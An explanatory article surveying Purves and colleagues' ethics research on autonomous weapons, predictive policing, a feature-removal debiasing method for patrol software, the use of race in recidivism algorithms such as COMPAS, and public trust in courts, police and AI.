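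People ordinarily have a right not to be killed, so the doctrine needs an explanation of how soldiers lose it. The explanation begins with a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist, for example, has to obey the local police, who could not otherwise protect the people they serve. Similarly, soldiers give up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, because the enemy could not otherwise defend their own country. Soldiers accept these terms implicitly when they enlist. Each side gains the same permission to target the other's soldiers, and the rules spare both sides needless suffering.

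Skerker and colleagues argue that one can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties. To have duties, one must see moral rules as more than the rules of a game, which requires some grasp of the value of human life. People learn that value by knowing that they will die and by caring about their own projects. A machine without fears or desires cannot learn it this way. Even a sociopath is better placed to understand it, because he at least values his own life.

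The officer who launches an autonomous weapon has permission to kill but cannot pass it on to the weapon, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her financial records cannot send them to another firm without her agreement. The officer therefore wrongs the soldiers the weapon kills, even if it kills only legitimate targets. A missile officer on a submarine does not wrong the soldiers he kills, because he does the targeting himself and can understand its seriousness from any distance.

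This avoids the problem about wrong reasons, because it requires only that the killer be able to act for moral reasons, even if they don't do so. A hateful soldier usually has that ability and a machine doesn't, so the machine's lack of hatred doesn't remove the objection to it. The argument also supports part of Sparrow's view, since it explains how using a perfectly accurate weapon could disrespect the people it kills.

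The argument is weakest in its claim that the officer is not the one doing the targeting. Robillard holds that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it. If so, the weapon is a complicated tool, and people still hold the permission. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers stand in a moral relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise soldiers could target a retired engineer over an aircraft he worked on 30 years earlier. That is a good reason not to give the permission to the designers, but it doesn't show that the officer lacks it. For their argument to work, the machine must have enough agency to come between the officer and the target, but too little to have duties. They think a sophisticated weapon would fit, because its speed and accuracy could let it follow the rules of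 war without understanding them.

Skerker and colleagues justify the exchange of rights partly by its benefits to both sides. If autonomous weapons were better than people at recognizing surrender, soldiers on both sides might benefit from letting enemy officers use them. Skerker and colleagues would answer that soldiers cannot give a right of this kind to a machine, however much everyone would gain. But it is less clear why soldiers could not give the enemy officer a wider permission to kill by means of a machine. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save.

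## What has Purves argued about AI in policing, courts and public trust?

In his work on policing and courts, Purves asks who bears the burdens of AI programs, whether those people accept them, and when the institutions that use the programs deserve trust. Most of his and his co-authors' objections to autonomous weapons don't apply to a program that directs police patrols, because it doesn't kill anyone and officers still decide what to do when they arrive.

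### The policing project

Much of this work came out of "Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Policing: An Ethical Analysis", the project that Purves led with Jenkins. The US National Science Foundation funded it from 2019 to 2023, and Purves puts the total award at $509,946. The project produced two reports. Cal Poly dates the first, a research roadmap, to September 2020 and the second, a set of recommendations, to August 2023. Purves joined Gainesville's Police Advisory Council between the two reports.

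The second report, *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins 2023), gives advice mainly to software developers, but also to police departments and community groups. Place-based algorithmic patrol management is the form of predictive policing that directs patrols to particular places. Purves and Jenkins say that anyone judging such a system should first ask what policing is for. Their answer is preventing crime and disorder, ideally through deterrence.

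Purves described two themes in the recommendations in Northwestern University's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* (2023): what developers can do about bias, starting with their choice of data, and how police can use the software to build trust with residents. The choice of data matters because software that relies only on crime data, especially arrests, can keep sending patrols back to minority neighborhoods even if the police collected the data without racial bias.

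Purves and Jenkins assume that place-based policing is "here to stay". They say an evaluation should ideally begin by asking whether a technology will benefit society, but police had already used this one for more than a decade. They don't recommend a moratorium, though they say their advice is compatible with one. They add that it may be wrong to adopt the software at all if departments and developers can't meet the standards Purves and Jenkins set out.

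Police abolitionists, such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, oppose having a state police force at all, so advice on improving police software is of little use to them. Purves is more open to their objection in *Five ethical challenges facing data-driven policing* (2022), where he and his co-authors allow that using data responsibly may require reexamining the role of the police in society.

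The premise is also an uncertain forecast. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, one of the most popular of these programs, in spring 2020. Purves and Jenkins reply that a plan by the city's police still listed "enhancing data-driven policing" as the first activity for reducing crime, but the plan dates from 2019, before the department dropped PredPol. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), offer some newer support for the premise. One speaker suggested that AI forecasts of this kind could become integral to police software.

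### Fairness without bias

Critics of predictive policing usually object that the data are racially biased. If officers patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there. Software trained on those arrests sends more patrols to the same streets, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the forecast.

Purves thinks this complaint is often inconclusive. In "Fairness in algorithmic policing" (2022), he points out that some programs rely on crimes that the public reports. Los Angeles, for example, used PredPol to forecast car theft. The owner of a stolen car usually doesn't know who took it, so the thief's race can't affect the report. Forecasts based on public reports might even send too few officers to Black neighborhoods. In one survey, 78% of white Americans but only 54% of Black Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed.

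Purves's own objection is that even if the forecasts are accurate and officers act in good faith, heavier patrols expose innocent residents to more mistaken stops, searches and arrests, and in the worst case to being killed by mistake. If the high-risk areas are mostly Black, innocent Black residents bear most of this risk for the sake of everyone's security. Critics object to racial profiling for the same reason.

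Defenders of profiling, including the philosopher David Boonin, reply that the people it burdens may also benefit the most. In 2015, Black Americans made up 13.3% of the population but 52.3% of the homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded. This argument seems to apply even better to patrols, since they prevent crime mainly where officers are present.

Purves answers with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. An attacker is sawing through an elevator cable to kill the man inside. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man in the elevator is committed to nonviolence and refuses to let her. Parry thinks it would be wrong to shoot, because people can refuse to let others use their welfare to justify doing harm. If five people are in the elevator and only one wants to be rescued, the passer-by may shoot, but only that person's life counts in favor of it. Refusals matter most when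 a rescue endangers innocent bystanders, because the rescue then needs a much larger benefit to justify it.

Purves treats policing as this kind of rescue. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra patrols would prevent 50 burglaries a year in a neighborhood and lead officers to search 10 innocent residents by mistake. If four in five residents validly refuse the patrols, only about 10 of the 50 prevented burglaries count in favor of the patrols. That may not be enough to justify 10 mistaken searches, even if 50 would be.

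A refusal is valid only if it is reasonable, so disliking the officers' race would not be enough. Purves argues that many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse, because they have grounds to distrust the police and because parents have a duty to protect their sons, who face the greatest risk of police violence. He also draws on the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who argues that people owe less to a society's laws if that society denies them a fair share of its benefits.

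It is much less clear how many people refuse. Purves knew of no survey about predictive policing, and the closest evidence poses a problem for his argument. In a 2020 Gallup poll that he cites, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. If that measured consent, about 40 of the 50 burglaries would still count, and the patrols might well be fair. But people can want police nearby without agreeing to let software send more of them, and most people in some neighborhoods might refuse even if the national average suggests otherwise.

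The argument also applies to patrols that a sergeant plans with a paper map. The main problem software adds is that consent becomes harder to get, because police can't explain a forecast that they don't understand or that a company keeps secret. Purves tentatively recommends involving residents in decisions about strategy and addressing local causes of crime, which may not require more patrols.

Atlantic City tried something like this in 2017. Civic groups and the city government improved security in places that a risk map had identified, and the police sent extra officers there. Crime fell by 36% from the year before, though comparing two years doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the program.

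### Removing features that correlate with race

Purves and Jenkins have also worked on bias in the software itself. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024), they worked with Einarsson, Oestmo and others to test a way of removing information that correlates with race from a crime forecast. *Criminal Justice Ethics* published the study on December 8, 2025, according to Cal Poly.

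The forecast comes from ResourceRouter, a program by the company SoundThinking. It uses about 150 features, such as the weather, the time of day and earlier crimes. Even a feature that has nothing to do with police behavior can correlate with race. Liquor stores, for example, may be concentrated in minority neighborhoods. The method has six steps:

1. Measure how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, which is called its gain.
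2. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the racial or ethnic makeup of an area.
3. Remove the features that correlate with race and contribute little.
4. Remove any other feature whose gain and correlation together exceed a limit.
5. Retrain the model on the remaining features.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no feature exceeds the limit or the model becomes too inaccurate.

For step 4, Einarsson and colleagues use the formula ½[ln(2 + 10gc + 20gc³) − 0.69], where g is the gain and c the correlation. The result is about zero if either is zero, and the cubed term gives extra weight to strong correlations. With a gain of 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.08, and one of 0.6 gives about 0.21.

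They illustrate the method with a toy model with 20 features. They remove six in the first round and retrain the model on the other 14. The remaining features now matter more to the predictions, which pushes one of them over the limit. After they remove it and retrain the model on 13 features, none exceeds the limit and the process stops.

Einarsson and colleagues then tested the method on models for four police agencies in different regions of the United States, with ten repetitions in most cases. They measured accuracy by how often a model assigned a higher risk to a place and shift where a crime happened than to one where none did. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the four cities. One sentence in the preprint states that removing the features "did significantly degrade" performance, but the word "not" is probably missing, since the next sentence and the abstract both contradict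 that statement.

The method often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and the median household income. Einarsson and colleagues think the models didn't need these features because others carried much the same information. But they acknowledge that the software might therefore still send officers to the same streets. In that case, the model would look less biased but residents would notice no difference.

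They measure fairness by demographic parity, which means that each group receives patrols in proportion to its share of the population. But they leave achieving strict parity to future work, so the new study doesn't show that police can distribute patrols this way without losing accuracy. An earlier method by George Mohler and colleagues did match patrols to the population, but it made the forecasts less accurate.

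There are two other reasons for caution. Two of the researchers, Oestmo and Lester Wollman, worked for SoundThinking, which sells the program. The researchers had also added census data to the features the live product uses, to give the method more to remove, so some of the features it removed may never have been in the product.

### Race and the risk of reoffending

Many American courts use similar software, called COMPAS, to assess people instead of places. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend within two years of release. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developers dispute the analysis, and scholars disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair. In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (2023),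 Purves and Davis assume that they are unfair and ask whether courts may correct them by letting the algorithm use race.

One way is to set separate thresholds, so that a white defendant counts as high risk from a score of 6 and a Black defendant only from a score of 8. Another is to calculate the score differently for each group. For example, unstable housing might add points only for white defendants, and a lack of schooling only for Black defendants, if each factor predicts reoffending only in that group.

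Here is an invented example of how many defendants each system might wrongly label high risk, out of every 100 in each group who would not reoffend:

| System | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold of 6 for everyone | 40 | 20 |
| Threshold of 8 for Black defendants, 6 for white defendants | 20 | 20 |
| Separate tracks | 15 | 15 |

Both changes make the error rates equal, but Purves and Davis distinguish them by asking who is made worse off, and compared with what. Separate thresholds leave the error rate for white defendants unchanged at 20 in 100. But suppose that the threshold for Black defendants, 8, would have produced only 10 errors in 100 among white defendants. Every white defendant would then prefer that threshold before knowing anything about his own score.

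Separate tracks don't put a whole group at a disadvantage in this way. A white defendant with unstable housing would do better on the Black track, but one with stable housing and little schooling would do worse on it. The change leaves some people in both groups worse off, though the average member of each group gains.

On Purves's account of harm, which uses a similar comparison, the new threshold harms no white defendant, because each would have received the same label without it. But white defendants can still object that the court holds them to a stricter standard because of their race. Purves and Davis accept this as a pro tanto objection to separate thresholds, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh.

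The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had argued that separate tracks, unlike separate thresholds, probably don't count as unequal treatment under American law, partly because race affects the outcome only remotely, by determining which other facts the algorithm uses. Purves and Davis reply with an example of two defendants who differ only in race. Each has two drug convictions and six points from other factors, and the threshold for high risk is 10. If the white track adds two points per conviction and the Black track adds one, the white defendant scores 10 and the Black defendant 8. Race alone determines which of them is high risk, so its effect seems as direct as it could be.

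Purves and Davis also reject a comparison with affirmative action, because a university with limited places must turn one applicant away to admit another, while a court can label any number of defendants low risk. This is true of defendants, but it leaves out the victims of those who reoffend. They may be worse off, since a higher threshold for Black defendants means that more of the Black defendants who will reoffend are labelled low risk. Purves and Davis suggest that courts with a choice should perhaps prefer separate tracks, but they leave open whether separate thresholds are wrong.

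Purves later questioned views on which fairness depends on whether a trait such as race helped cause the outcome. He gave a talk called "Against the causal account of algorithmic fairness" in April and August 2024, and late that year listed a paper with that title as under review. Separate tracks are a hard case for any such view, since they use race on purpose and may reduce errors for both groups.

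### Trust in institutions and in AI

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of eluding the police in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted COMPAS, a program that rated him high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the program's method was a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2022), Purves and Davis argue that relying on such a program can make courts and police less legitimate, even if the program is fair and more accurate than a person.

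Purves and Davis begin with the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness in people. On this account, your doctor is trustworthy if she is competent and treats the fact that you are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what you need. It is doubtful that a court or a police department can act for reasons, and Purves and his co-authors also deny that machines can. For institutions, Purves and Davis therefore replace the doctor's motive with a requirement that rules, procedures and incentives be successfully designed to make staff do what people count on them to do.

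Purves and Davis use the example of the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry found that supervision had been inadequate. Purves and Davis say the department would have been less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of the poor supervision. For the same reason, a strong internal affairs division can make a department more trustworthy without making any officer a better person.

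They add that a fully trustworthy institution must also give people adequate reason to believe it is competent and responsive. Secret or unintelligible algorithms make this difficult. A defendant who cannot learn what raised his score has no way to check whether the court treated him fairly.

Purves concedes in "Fairness in algorithmic policing" that an analyst's hunches may be less transparent than an algorithm, but one can at least ask the analyst to justify them.

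The link between trust and legitimacy is more controversial. Purves and Davis hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy weakens as people lose trust in it, and they accept that this could happen even to an institution that deserves trust. On this view, a false rumor could make an honest court less legitimate. It may be better to say that the rumor makes the court less effective, and that only real untrustworthiness affects its legitimacy.

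In their 2024 abstract, Purves and colleagues extend the account to AI. Companies and governments often define trustworthy AI by a list of properties, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, without explaining why a system with those properties deserves trust. Philosophers who have tried to explain this face a dilemma. If only full moral agents can be trustworthy, it makes no sense to call an AI system trustworthy, but if reliability is enough, even a good hammer is trustworthy.

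Purves and colleagues try to avoid both results by treating an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. On their account, the system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, it responds to the morally relevant facts about the decision, and there is public evidence of both. The second condition is broader than the one for institutions, which covered only what people count on them to do. It also raises the problem of who decides which facts are morally relevant, since people who disagree about the use of race in sentencing would also disagree about whether a system meets it.

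They limit the account to AI that informs decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some benefit or harm. COMPAS fits because a judge may use its score to decide how long someone stays in prison. Patrol software doesn't seem to fit, since it ranks places and a patrol isn't something individuals qualify for. People would still have to ask whether they can trust the police department that uses it.
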